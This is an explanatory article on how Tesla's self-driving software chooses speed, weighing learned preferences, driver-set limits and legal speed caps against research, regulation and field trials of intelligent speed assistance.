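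The order of the tests may have helped the learning system, since everyone tried it second, after more practice. The drivers also knew that the systems adapted to them in some way. The largest improvement was in set-speed interventions, which fell from 39.76% of the time to 12.42%. But the software had copied earlier settings and the researchers counted only new ones, so a car that simply remembered the driver's set speed for each stretch of road could achieve much of that reduction.

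Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, tried to predict what a driver wants before the driver intervenes. They studied one experienced driver in a Renault on a three-lane French highway. The driver had to leave the accelerator to the adaptive cruise control on one round trip, drove manually on another, and could override the system on a third. The researchers recorded 223 overtakes and trained their model on the 140 in which the driver had controlled the acceleration or overridden the system.

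The researchers sorted these overtakes into strong, moderate and almost no acceleration. A classifier then predicted the right group in 25 of 28 test cases (89%), using conditions in the five seconds before each overtake. The driver mostly intervened when stuck close behind a slower vehicle and well below the target speed. This supports the designers' view that the speed a driver wants depends on the traffic. But the data came from one driver on one highway, and the researchers had only compared the predicted accelerations with recordings, not yet used them to control a car.

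### What a correction does not reveal

In the example above, the driver may have braked from 60 to 52 because of rain, but a simple learner would still drive at 58.4 on the next dry day. The driver might equally have braked for a child near the kerb, a turning or a lorry ahead.

A driver's speed just after taking over from the assistance is often a poor guide to how fast they like to go. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. To study only those in which the driver carried on in the same lane, they excluded turns, lane changes, stops at lights or signs, and unclear cases. This left 6,206 takeovers (38%), which reviewers had to identify from video and vehicle data. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off, so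 the driver's speed in the next few seconds was largely a response to that vehicle.

One solution is to learn a separate preference for each situation, but this requires much more data. With four types of road, wet and dry surfaces, and light and heavy traffic, there are 16 combinations. At a learning rate of 0.2, four consistent corrections move the estimate 59% of the way to the driver's preference, so the car would need 64 corrections to get that far in all 16. A neural network can reduce the number of corrections by applying what it learns in one situation to similar ones, but it may then apply the driver's caution in rain to dry roads. The model also needs the right inputs, and the one that Xu and colleagues built has none for weather or the curve of the road.

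*Drive My Way* (2026) combines long-term preferences, learned from thirty drivers in a simulator, with short-term instructions about driving style. A driver in a hurry can ask for a different style without changing the long-term preference. However, *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) finds that existing methods rely on coarse style labels and that there is still no general framework for safe and efficient personalisation.

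Tesla's August 2026 software invites drivers to select a reason on the screen after they take over. The answers could separate "too fast" from "wrong lane" if drivers answer carefully just after an intervention. Tesla presents the question as a way to improve Self-Driving in general, not to set the driver's own speed.

Accidental corrections are harder to explain afterwards. Participants in the simulator study found it irritating to undo what the car had learned by mistake. Schwager and colleagues suggest classifying each intervention and learning only from those that a driver repeats at the same place over several drives. This would filter out most accidental corrections, but the car would learn more slowly.

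A driver who does nothing is also hard to interpret. Some methods for training robots treat every moment without a correction as approval and reinforce what the robot was doing, but a driver who doesn't correct the car may be looking elsewhere. Tesla's cabin camera could show when the driver is watching the road, but an attentive driver may still tolerate a speed that feels slightly wrong. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the overtakes in which their driver had not intervened, but their model then learns nothing from overtakes the car handled well.

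With FSD, drivers are probably also less likely to correct a speed that is too high than one that is too low, because braking switches the assistance off while pressing the accelerator leaves it on. If so, software that treats a lack of correction as approval will gradually learn to drive too fast. Its designers could compensate by giving more weight to braking, but they would have to estimate how many drivers had put up with a speed they found too high.

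Some drivers want to break the limit. The Porsche learning system could exceed both the legal limit and the set speed on its display because it learned from the driver's earlier corrections. A legal cap would hold the car to 50 km/h where that is the limit, even if it had learned a preference for 57. But such a cap is itself a hard ceiling, so designers who adopt it have to solve the same technical problem they cite as an objection to the driver's setting. The cap also depends on the car detecting the right limit.

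People who share a car may also prefer different speeds, and a cautious driver could end up with speeds the car learned from a faster partner. According to Tesla's American manual, the car stores the chosen speed profile with the driver profile, and it could store a learned preference there too. This works only if each driver switches to the right profile. For someone new to the car, it could start with a slow default.

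Studies also disagree on whether people want a car that drives as they do. Schwager and colleagues cite two in which drivers preferred a style like their own and two in which they preferred a more defensive one. A car that learned from manual driving could therefore drive too fast for an owner who is comfortable at high speed only when in control. The corrections an owner makes while the assistance is on are better evidence of what they want from the car.

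The most common complaint in the simulator study was that the display did not show why the car chose a different speed. It could show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower, and participants wanted an icon or a short text giving the reason. Several rated the ordinary system higher overall because of this, even though they preferred the learned speeds. Tesla could avoid the same complaint by displaying the speed the car has learned. If the driver could then correct that number with the scroll wheel, the car would again have an adjustable speed setting, which would start at the learned speed.

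## The case for letting the driver set the limit

Many owners think that whoever pays the speeding fine should decide how fast the car goes. In Electrek, Fred Lambert accepted the blame for a speeding ticket in Quebec but argued that "responsibility runs both ways" and that Tesla should let drivers set the speed again if it wants them to answer for it. He now uses FSD mainly on highways, where Standard cruises at 111 km/h, which he finds acceptable, and drives himself on side streets.

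Carmakers also argued for the driver's control at a meeting in September 2023, while UN experts were drafting the rules for Level 2 systems. The International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers (OICA) said that some factors require a decision only the driver can make. The factors listed in UNECE's *ADAS* (2023), a summary of the meeting, include misdetected limits, poor infrastructure, ambiguous situations, traffic flow and speedometer error.

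In *Car industry piling on the pressure*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which opposed OICA, says OICA and another association, AVERE, made the broader demand that drivers be free to set any speed on any type of road. AVERE represents the electric vehicle industry, including Tesla. Tesla later removed the setting for its American drivers.

### OICA's five reasons

When a car misreads a speed limit sign, the driver has to correct it. In *Less control on FSD v14*, a Cybertruck forum thread, the owner georgek43 describes a road where the limit rises from 15 mph back to 25. The car sometimes missed the change, and the owner would use the scroll wheel to raise the speed to 25. In version 14, switching from the Sloth profile to Chill made little difference, while Standard took the car to 35 mph.

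Poor infrastructure can cause a car to get the speed limit wrong even when its camera works. Intelligent speed assistance warns drivers about the limit or holds the car to it, and the European Union's rules for it mention missing, vandalised and misplaced signs. Suppose a town lowers a limit from 50 to 30 km/h and someone steals the new sign before the map company updates its data. The car will still use 50 as the limit, but a resident knows to set 30.

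Even opponents of OICA's position accept that speed-limit data are poor. In *Vehicle manufacturers and safety experts call for database of all speed limits* (2023), ETSC and the European carmakers' association ACEA warned the EU against leaving most roads out of a planned database of speed-limit changes.

A car may detect every sign correctly and still be unable to determine which limit applies. For example, a sign might set a limit of 80 km/h "when wet". If one lane is dry and the other has puddles an hour after a shower, the driver has to judge whether the road counts as wet.

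Keeping up with traffic is a different kind of reason, because the driver wants to exceed the actual limit, not just the one the car has detected. Lambert gives the example of a car doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone while everyone else drives at 60. How strong this reason is depends on whether matching faster traffic makes driving safer.

Finally, manufacturers build speedometers to read high. If a speedometer shows 54 km/h when the car is travelling at 50, a system that holds the displayed speed to 50 will drive at about 46. The driver has to set 54 to travel at a legal limit of 50. This error justifies setting the system only a few kilometres per hour above the limit, and designers could remove the problem by having the system control true speed instead of displayed speed.

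Except for traffic flow, OICA's reasons are compatible with obeying the law. A misread sign, a stolen sign and a half-dry road each call for a correction on one stretch of road, so they support a control that the driver can change quickly. But they are weaker grounds for a standing offset, because it also applies on every road where the car has the right limit. They do not support letting the driver set any speed anywhere.

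### Reasons to go slower than the software

Drivers sometimes know of a reason to slow down that the car cannot detect. Ice is the clearest case. The distance a car needs to brake to a stop is

braking distance = *v*² / (2 × deceleration)

If the tyres allow a deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road, 5 on a wet one and 1.5 on ice, a car braking from 80 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop on the dry road, 49 on the wet one and 165 on ice. To stop within 35 metres on ice, it could travel at no more than 37 km/h. A camera can detect snow, but black ice looks much like a wet road. A driver who has heard the forecast, or felt the tyres slip at the last junction, can set a lower maximum before the car reaches the ice.

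A trailer lengthens the braking distance and can start to sway at high speed. Only the driver knows how heavily it is loaded and whether the weight is well balanced. Many countries also have a lower speed limit for cars with trailers, which ordinary speed limit signs do not show.

On an unfamiliar road, a lower speed gives the driver more time to supervise. The car covers 100 metres of visible road in 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h and in 6 seconds at 60 km/h. Someone who drives the road every day knows what comes after each bend and may not need the extra second and a half. Car parks often have no posted limit, and georgek43 found that version 14 drove through them much too fast.

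Passenger comfort is another reason to let the driver set the limit, although a speed setting may only partly satisfy passengers. Two owners in the same thread reported that their wives wanted FSD off. One of them described sharp swerves around obstacles that did not exist, abrupt starts and sudden braking. A lower maximum speed would make some of these movements gentler but would not stop them.

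The same setting can both allow speeding and restrain the software. Lambert's old offset would have let the car break the limit in Quebec, but it would have kept the car well below the speed that led to the ticket. The effect depends on how fast the car drives without the setting. Drivers in the Porsche study mostly used the lever to go faster, but their cars kept to the detected limit unless someone raised the speed. In a car that exceeds the limit by itself, drivers would have more reason to use the same lever to slow down.

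### Authority, ability and responsibility

Lambert's complaint reflects a general design principle for systems that people and machines control together: nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ability is having the skill and means to do something, authority is permission to do it, and responsibility is the duty to do it properly and answer for the result.

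Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues connect these concepts with control and accountability in a single model in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. *Meaningful human control* (2021), by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, makes it a design requirement that a person's responsibility be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.

Drivers of Level 2 cars remain fully responsible, even for manoeuvres the system starts, according to the European Union's published text of UN Regulation No 171. The controls determine how much authority drivers have over speed.

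A preset profile gives the driver full control over whether the software drives but little over how fast. A driver who dislikes the speed can switch FSD off, and defenders of profiles can say that this is enough. But switching it off means giving up the assistance, including steering, to correct a difference of perhaps 10 km/h.

With an adjustable maximum, the driver sets the top speed and knows what it is. This makes it reasonable to hold the driver responsible for speeding, but not for everything connected with speed, because the software still controls how late the car brakes and whether it passes a row of parked cars at 30 or 20.

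The principle can also support restricting drivers' choice of speed. Someone who overestimates how fast it is safe to drive on an unlit road has more authority to set the speed than ability to judge it, and a lower cap on the setting would reduce that mismatch.

The manufacturer could instead take responsibility for the speed rather than give the driver authority over it. JCERRN, a poster in the forum thread, would accept the new system if Tesla paid both the speeding ticket and the resulting increase in insurance premiums. This would satisfy the principle just as well, but it would require changing who is liable.

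In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues studied how drivers experience shared authority over steering. In a simulator, 24 people used an automated system to overtake slower traffic on a country road. On every drive, the system would have hit a motorcyclist if the driver had not intervened. In one mode, the driver and the system could turn the wheel at the same time. In the other, the system gave up the steering as soon as the driver applied a light force, and gradually took it back after the driver stopped.

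Drivers tended to feel less understood by the car the more they and the system pulled against each other. Participants also felt less in control when the car resisted their steering or seemed to be trying to do something else. George and colleagues recommend making interventions effortless and clarifying who has authority over what.

A driver who must keep pressing a pedal to correct the car's speed is in a similar conflict, and a speed setting would avoid it. But the experiment does not test this directly, because the researchers fixed the car's speed at 50 km/h. The participants were also all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

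### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it means that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned this idea into two conditions that also apply to cars. They started from Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

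The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond reliably to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and the relevant facts around it, so that different reasons or facts would lead to different behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It was right about most photos, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A car could choose a suitable speed by a similar coincidence. If it drives slowly down a street only because other Teslas have done so, it may not slow down further when a school opens there.

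A system can be under meaningful human control by tracking the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers, not only those of the driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require automated cars to follow all traffic rules and sometimes unwritten conventions, but possibly not an individual driver's reading of those conventions.

This gives stronger support to lowering the maximum than to raising it. A driver with a carsick child has a good reason to go slower, and traffic rules normally allow it. An adjustable maximum lets the car respond to that reason exactly. With profiles, the driver can only choose a slower one and see whether it is slow enough. A driver who is late for work also has a reason, but a maximum above the speed limit would track it at the expense of the lawmakers' reasons. When Standard drove at 78 in a 50 zone, it tracked neither the driver's reasons nor the lawmakers',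 since Lambert did not want that speed and it was illegal.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an army could fail this condition. Its programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

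Profiles risk creating the same gap. Tesla's engineers are in the best position to know how the Standard profile sets its speed, but Tesla makes the driver responsible for that speed. The driver cannot tell in advance whether Standard will drive 4 mph over the limit or 17. A driver who sets a maximum at least knows the highest speed the system will set.

Tesla could narrow the gap without restoring the setting by publishing a top speed for each profile. This would help with another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirements, which is that users should check beforehand that a system lets them do what they ought to do, and its designers should not make that check unduly difficult.

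*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) applies the tracking and tracing conditions to 99 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or an early version of FSD. Bad weather and inadequate infrastructure were among the causes of tracking failures, which agrees with OICA's account of where drivers know better. Tracing depended partly on how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions. The results show that the car can misjudge its surroundings, but they don't show that a speed setting is the right remedy, because the researchers looked at features such as emergency braking and blind spot monitoring.

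### Objections

A driver may set a high limit and forget about it. Someone who adds 20 km/h to keep up with motorway traffic may leave the motorway and drive through a village at 70 km/h instead of 50. Resetting the offset at the end of each drive or whenever the posted limit changes makes this less likely. Some drivers would then raise it again out of habit, so a reset prevents accidental speeding better than deliberate speeding. Drivers can forget that they selected a profile such as Hurry as easily as they can forget a numerical offset.

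The objection that a fixed number does not adapt to conditions is weaker for a maximum than for a target speed, because the software can still drive slower than the maximum. But if a driver sets a maximum of 60 for a rainstorm and the rain stops, the car will go slower than necessary until the driver raises it.

Supporters of the new system can also point out that drivers choose their own profile. Another forum member, REM, had seen a video in which a driver complained about speeding while using Mad Max the whole time. That driver could hardly have expected the car to keep to the limit. The argument is weaker for the middle profiles, whose names indicate little about speed. On the road where georgek43 needed 25 mph, neither Chill nor Standard provided it, so having a choice of profiles did not make up for being unable to set the speed.

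SCTesla, a third member, thinks owners have already consented. SCTesla says Tesla made it known before version 14 reached the Cybertruck that drivers would lose the setting, and that owners received the update early because they had opted for advanced software. georgek43, who mentions paying $8,000 for FSD, was not persuaded. Advance notice makes the change fairer to owners who could have waited, but it does not help them predict the car's speed, and other road users never agreed to the change.

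REM also believes that drivers can train their own cars, and says repeated feedback has stopped the truck from speeding on several local roads with incorrect limits. Even if this works, it is a slow replacement for a setting. The driver can correct the car only after it has set the wrong speed, and is responsible for that speed in the meantime.

### Software below a driver's ceiling

In a hybrid design, the software chooses the speed up to a ceiling that the driver sets. Suppose a driver towing a caravan sets a ceiling of 90 km/h. On a dry, empty road where the software would choose 105, the car drives at 90. If heavy rain leads the software to choose 75, the car slows to 75 without any action from the driver. The driver uses what they know about the caravan to set the ceiling, and the software adjusts the speed below it for weather, bends and traffic.

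Ordinary cars already have a similar function for manual driving. A Euro NCAP protocol describes a speed limitation function that lets drivers set a speed they do not want the car to exceed. Below that speed, they use the accelerator as usual. In the hybrid, the software controls the accelerator, but the driver still sets the limit.

Tesla has built this design too, in version 13 and in its European system. In American cars the offset is now only a warning, and Lambert suggests a switch that would make it a limit again. georgek43 would keep the profiles as the default and make the maximum optional. Both proposals would leave the system unchanged for drivers who are happy with it.

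A ceiling only helps when the car is going too fast. If the software misses the end of a 15 mph zone, raising the ceiling to 25 does not make the car speed up. The old set speed in version 11 could make it speed up because it was a target. To deal fully with OICA's first reason, the hybrid would need a second control that let the driver correct the detected limit, for example by confirming that it is now 25.

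Someone also has to decide how high drivers may set their own limit. A regulator could let them lower it as far as they like but raise it only slightly above the detected limit. Drivers could then slow the car for ice, a trailer or a passenger, and the small margin would cover speedometer error. If the car mistook a 50 zone for a 30 zone, they would still have to use the accelerator or correct the detected limit. Only drivers who wanted to keep up with traffic well above the limit would need a larger margin.

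## The case for holding the car to the legal limit

Many owners want to choose the speed ceiling themselves, and Tesla wants its software to choose the speed. A third group thinks neither drivers nor manufacturers should be able to program a car to keep driving above the legal limit. This group would still let drivers set any speed below the limit and exceed it briefly with the accelerator.

In a letter of 30 April 2026 to the EU committee that will vote on Tesla's system, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits people expect from automation. Claims Journal reports that the agency recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed the function that allows this. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (September 2026), the European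 Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked the EU to reject Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed, both of which it considers unlawful.

Sweden's legal argument is that a state undermines its own speed limits if it approves equipment for exceeding them. Its safety argument is that a driver's speed creeps up through impatience or inattention, while a car that controls its own speed can keep to a known limit for hours, an advantage lost when the car is allowed an offset. Tesla later reduced the maximum offset, but this does not meet the Swedish request because the car can still stay above the limit throughout a speed zone.

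Tesla answers that the driver remains in control of the car and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs. Denmark's road authority knew that drivers could set the system above the limit when it provisionally approved FSD. In response to Swedish criticism, it said that FSD is only driver assistance, so the driver is always fully responsible for keeping to the limit, according to B.T.'s *Færdselsstyrelsen efter svensk Tesla-skepsis* (2026). An Estonian official gave the same reason for approving the system but acknowledged that speeding remained a concern.

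Holding drivers responsible settles who is to blame for speeding but does little to prevent it. Drivers of ordinary cars are just as responsible, and they often speed. In a British trial, drivers exceeded the limit for 40% of the distance they drove on 30 mph roads when the car did nothing to stop them, according to World Highways' *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits*.

### A standing offset and a pressed pedal

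At the UN meeting in September 2023 where carmakers argued for driver control, ETSC's representative saw no justification for letting drivers set a speed above the limit, but called letting them override the limit with the accelerator "a good compromise". The group decided otherwise, and UNECE's *Assessment of speed variance* (2023) records only Norway and ETSC as dissenting.

Drivers can speed using either the accelerator or an offset, but ETSC accepts the accelerator and rejects the offset. The main reason for the distinction is that an offset stays in force until someone changes it, so a driver who stops thinking about speed keeps speeding. With the accelerator, the driver has to decide to press the pedal and then keep pressing it. If the driver's attention lapses and the foot relaxes, the car slows to the limit.

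The pedal also takes more effort than the lever, which drivers in the Porsche study preferred. If the lever had stopped at the limit, some of them would have used the pedal to go faster, and others would probably not have bothered to exceed the limit. The study cannot show how many.

The distinction is less sharp in practice. A driver can hold the accelerator down for an hour, so an override need not be brief, and after the first minute it is hardly a decision. A Tesla also may not brake for obstacles while the driver presses the accelerator, so a driver who is determined to speed could be safer using an offset than pressing the pedal. This is a drawback of Tesla's design more than of ETSC's principle, since a car could keep braking for obstacles during an override, but regulators would have to require it.

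The objection to offsets applies even more strongly to Tesla's American profiles, some of which exceed the limit without the driver asking.

### How intelligent speed assistance works

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), already fitted to European cars, is built on this distinction. It warns a driver who exceeds the limit, or holds the car to it, but the driver can always override the system. EU Regulation 2019/2144 has required ISA in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical requirements.

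The car first has to find the limit, using a camera, map data or both. It must recognise a speed limit sign no later than two seconds after passing it. In a test on public roads, it must have the correct limit over 90% or more of the whole route. Urban, non-urban and motorway roads are also scored separately, and the minimum for each is 80%. The test counts only undamaged, visible signs in weather that does not obscure them, and excludes limits that depend on rain, the time of day or a trailer. If the car has to assume a limit, it must display a question mark beside the number.

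The manufacturer must maintain this accuracy for 14 years and offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven.

When the speedometer shows more than the limit, the car has to respond in one of four ways. The manufacturer chooses which.

| Response | When it starts | When it ends at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | Sound stops after 5 seconds |
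| Flashing light, then a vibrating or stiffer accelerator | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | Pedal stops after 12 seconds |
| Stiffer accelerator alone | Within 1.5 seconds | After 20 seconds |
| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | No time limit, but the driver can override it |

The delay before the sound depends on how far the car is over the limit. In a 50 km/h zone, the driver hears it after five seconds at a steady 55 km/h and after three seconds at 65 km/h.

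Only speed control holds the car to the limit. It cuts the engine's power, and in cars and vans it may also brake, at no more than 3 m/s². The car must settle at the limit or up to 5 km/h below it. Carmakers want a margin partly because of speedometer error, which the Commission lets them reduce by calibrating the speedometer.

To override speed control, the driver presses the accelerator harder. The manufacturer cannot require the driver to press it all the way down, although drivers can choose that stricter setting. Speed control stays suspended until the car's speed falls back to the limit, the driver takes their foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds, or the car detects a lower limit. For example, if a driver overrides speed control to pass a tractor at 80 in a 70 zone, it resumes when the car slows to 70. If the car reaches a 50 sign while still doing 80, speed control resumes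 there and starts to slow the car.

The driver can also switch off all or part of ISA for the rest of the drive. It must come back on the next time the driver starts the car, and switching it back on by hand must not take more steps than switching it off.

These rules have a gap when cruise control is on. A driver whose foot is off the accelerator can't feel a warning through it, so the car must either slow to the limit or give a visual warning and a sound that may last no more than five seconds. A driver can therefore set ordinary cruise control to 60 in a 50 zone, hear a few seconds of beeping and carry on at 60. ETSC and the Swedish Transport Administration oppose the same sustained speeding in Tesla's system, and Tesla could fairly ask why it should face a stricter standard.

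In a presentation on the draft rules, ETSC proposed that cars on cruise control be required to use speed control together with a visual warning. The Commission did not adopt the proposal.

### Trials on the road

The British trial is old, but its design was unusually thorough. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, fitted 20 Skodas with ISA and lent them to drivers for six months each. The system was off for the first month, held the car to the limit for the next four, and was off again for the last. Drivers could override ISA with a button on the steering wheel or by flooring the accelerator. The 79 drivers in the analysis covered 570,660 km, including 352,109 km with ISA on.

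The 85th percentile speed, which only the fastest 15% of driving exceeds, fell by about 2.5 mph on 30 mph roads and by over 4 mph on 70 mph roads. The share of distance driven above the limit on 30 mph roads fell only from 40% to 35%, according to World Highways, but this probably understates the effect. The engineers had allowed some tolerance so that the cars could reach the limit uphill. This let the cars drift slightly above the limit on flat roads, so a driver who slowed from 38 mph to 31 still counted as speeding.

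Speeding largely returned in the final month. ISA restrained drivers while it was on but did not give them a lasting habit.

The researchers also measured how much of the distance people drove with the system overridden.

| Speed limit | Share of distance on override |
|---|---|
| 20 mph | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 16.3% |

Drivers overrode ISA most on 70 mph roads, mainly motorways. They hardly needed to on 60 mph roads, which are mostly country roads where bends and traffic keep speeds down. The 20 mph figure is less reliable because under 1% of the distance driven was on 20 mph roads. Young drivers, men, and people who had said they intended to speed overrode the system more than others. Lai and colleagues concluded that the drivers who most need ISA tend to use it least.

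Drivers could easily override ISA, but they left it on for over 80% of the distance on every kind of road, which supports ETSC's argument. The 16.3% of all motorway driving done with ISA overridden complicates that argument, because it is too much to consist only of short bursts to pass a lorry. After pressing the override button, a driver could stay above the limit until the car's speed dropped below it or the driver pressed a second button. That could take a long time on an open motorway, and an override that lasts that long works much like an offset.

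The override button in New York City's municipal vehicles suspends the limiter for 15 seconds. Drivers of the first 50 cars pressed it more than 600 times in 133,400 miles, mostly in the early weeks, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot*. That is about once every 220 miles. Even at 60 mph, 600 overrides would have covered only 150 miles, or 0.1% of the distance.

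New York's results cannot be attributed entirely to the shorter override, because the drivers were employees in vehicles that their employer tracked, and for most of the miles in the wider programme the limiter did not intervene until the car was about 11 mph over the limit.

That margin makes New York a useful test of what an offset does. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 vehicles with ISA against 270 similar vehicles without it, for 60 days before and after the city switched the limiters on. It counted only time when drivers had a chance to speed, defined as travelling no slower than 5 mph below the limit. In the vehicles with ISA, the share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell from 3.17% to 1.14%, a drop of 64%, while in the vehicles without it the share rose from 3.13% to 3.43%.

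Drivers spent as much time below the threshold, at 0 to 11 mph over the limit, as they had before. In another 130 vehicles, which had a history of speeding, time above the threshold fell by 49% and time just below it rose slightly. This second result is preliminary because it covers only 30 days before and 30 days after, with no control group. Still, the pattern suggests that a limiter with a margin reduces speeding above the margin but not within it, as ETSC would expect of an offset.

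The fixed margin was also largest, relative to the limit, where pedestrians are most at risk. Driving 11 mph over is 22% above a 50 mph limit but 55% above a 20 mph limit. Time above the threshold fell by 82% on 50 mph roads but by only 50% on 25 mph roads, although speed cameras and traffic had already kept that time low on the slower streets. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest trying a margin of 10% or 20% instead, or a smaller fixed one on city streets. In this respect, Tesla's percentage offset is better than a fixed margin.

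On one London bus route, speed limiters cut the share of time buses spent above the limit in 20 mph zones from 14.91% to 0.95%. On another, the share fell from 17.77% to 3.32%. Yahoodik and colleagues cite these figures from the city's transport authority.

The newest evidence comes from commercial fleets. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, interviewed 13 fleets that had adopted limiters, and most reported less speeding. One carrier's preventable collisions fell by 30%, according to Claims Journal's *Fleets Saw Sharp Drop in Collisions, Wear After Adopting GPS‑Based Speed Tech* (2026). These results come from interviews, not a controlled trial. A company that installs limiters may well improve its training and supervision at the same time, and one carrier's collisions can fall by chance.

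In all of these trials, the driver was steering and had a foot near the accelerator. A driver using a Level 2 system may rest that foot on the floor, so overriding the limiter takes a more deliberate movement. The same limiter might therefore prevent more speeding in an assisted car than it did in the Skodas, but none of these trials tested that.

### Wrong limits

A car that enforces the limit will sometimes enforce the wrong one. Thatcham Research, a British motor-safety organisation, tested three cars and found that the EU's accuracy measure makes ISA look more accurate than it seems to the driver. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that the worst of the three displayed the right limit for 91.3% of the distance, enough to meet the EU's 90% overall requirement, but at only 74.3% of the places where the limit changed.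 The best car scored 98.39% by distance and 90.3% at the changes.

On a 20 km route with ten changes of limit, a car might get two of the changes wrong and take 500 metres to correct itself each time. It would have the right limit for 19 km, or 95% of the route, but the driver would see it fail at two of the ten signs. Drivers notice these failures because they happen just when the speed should change.

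All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. If adaptive cruise control uses the limit, an error like this can make the car brake or accelerate sharply. Thatcham wants manufacturers to filter out impossible values and regulators to test accuracy at each change of limit.

American fleets have the same trouble. Inaccurate mapping of limits was their most common complaint, according to TruckNews' *Fleets cite safety, financial gains with intelligent speed assist*. A truck on a motorway slip road might be held to the limit of the street beside it. In New York, where roads run above and alongside each other, fleet managers corrected the limits by hand in the worst places. Yahoodik and colleagues recommend that other fleets find such places before they switch the limiters on.

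The strongest practical objection to a strict cap is that a car that detects too low a limit could be held far below the legal speed with traffic behind it. On a short stretch, the driver can override the cap by pressing the accelerator. For longer stretches, ETSC could accept a control that lets the driver correct the detected limit without also accepting an offset.

Errors that make the car read the speed limit as too high also weaken the case for a cap, though less obviously. The Tesla in the Belgian test was speeding with Speed Offset at zero, so removing the feature would not have slowed it. Sweden's demand would therefore not achieve much in towns without better detection of speed limits.

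### Annoyance and the off switch

Thatcham warns that wrong limits make drivers lose trust in ISA and switch it off. Drivers also switch off systems that are right but irritating. It is hard to say how often drivers switch off ISA. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that, of more than 500 lorry drivers surveyed in Germany, 16% said they turned off ISA and 56% said they turned off lane keeping. Car drivers may behave differently.

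Better data should exist, because the Commission's rules required manufacturers to report on ISA use every six months for two years from July 2024. The reports had to cover how much of the time and distance drivers had ISA switched on, and how much they drove above the limit it detected.

ETSC blames the irritation largely on the choice of warning. Its presentation on the draft rules includes ratings from a 2020 study by Carsten and colleagues, in which drivers judged five designs on usefulness and satisfaction. On a scale from −2 to 2, every design scored between 0.59 and 0.85 for usefulness. Satisfaction varied far more:

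- speed control alone: 0.23
- stiffer accelerator: −0.08
- speed control with a vibrating accelerator: −0.53
- warning sound: −0.78
- vibrating accelerator: −0.80

Drivers were happiest with the most restrictive design, as long as it didn't buzz or beep. This helps ETSC's case, because people usually assume that drivers will tolerate a warning more readily than a limit.

ETSC objected to warning sounds, pointing out that Regulation 2019/2144 requires feedback through the accelerator or by other "dedicated, appropriate and effective" means. It argued in *Justification of the Changes to the draft Commission Delegated Act* that a system cannot be effective if drivers turn it off. The Commission allowed the sounds anyway, so some of the annoyance that critics now hold against ISA comes from a design that ETSC opposed.

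Opinion surveys are less favourable to speed control than those ratings. Yahoodik and colleagues cite a survey of 1,802 American drivers in which 63.8% accepted a system that only warns the driver and 51.5% accepted one that prevents acceleration past the limit. Most respondents had probably never driven with either. In the British trial, satisfaction dipped after the first month with ISA and then rose. By the end, 62% of the drivers approved of fitting it to all new vehicles, and 56% approved of making everyone use it. These drivers had volunteered for the trial, though, so they may have been more favourable to speed control than most.

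The off switch matters less in a Level 2 car. A driver who switches off a beep loses nothing and has a more pleasant drive. If FSD could not exceed the limit unless the driver pressed the accelerator, a driver who wanted to cruise at 60 in a 50 zone would have to keep a foot on the pedal or give up the assistance and steer. Many would presumably settle for 50. Others would turn off the assistance and drive faster themselves, which a cap on the assistance could not prevent.

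### Traffic behind

Drivers who keep to the limit often find another car close behind them. In the British trial, participants felt safer with ISA in most situations, but less safe when overtaking or in fast-moving traffic, and slightly less safe on motorways. These are feelings and not crash records, but they fit the finding that drivers overrode ISA most often on the fastest roads.

For brief needs, such as merging or finishing an overtaking manoeuvre, ETSC again says the driver can press the accelerator. New York gave its drivers the 15-second button for the same situations. Brief overrides do not help someone who spends half an hour on a road where everyone else is doing 10 km/h over the limit. That driver can move to a slower lane if there is one, and otherwise has to put up with the car behind or hold the accelerator down.

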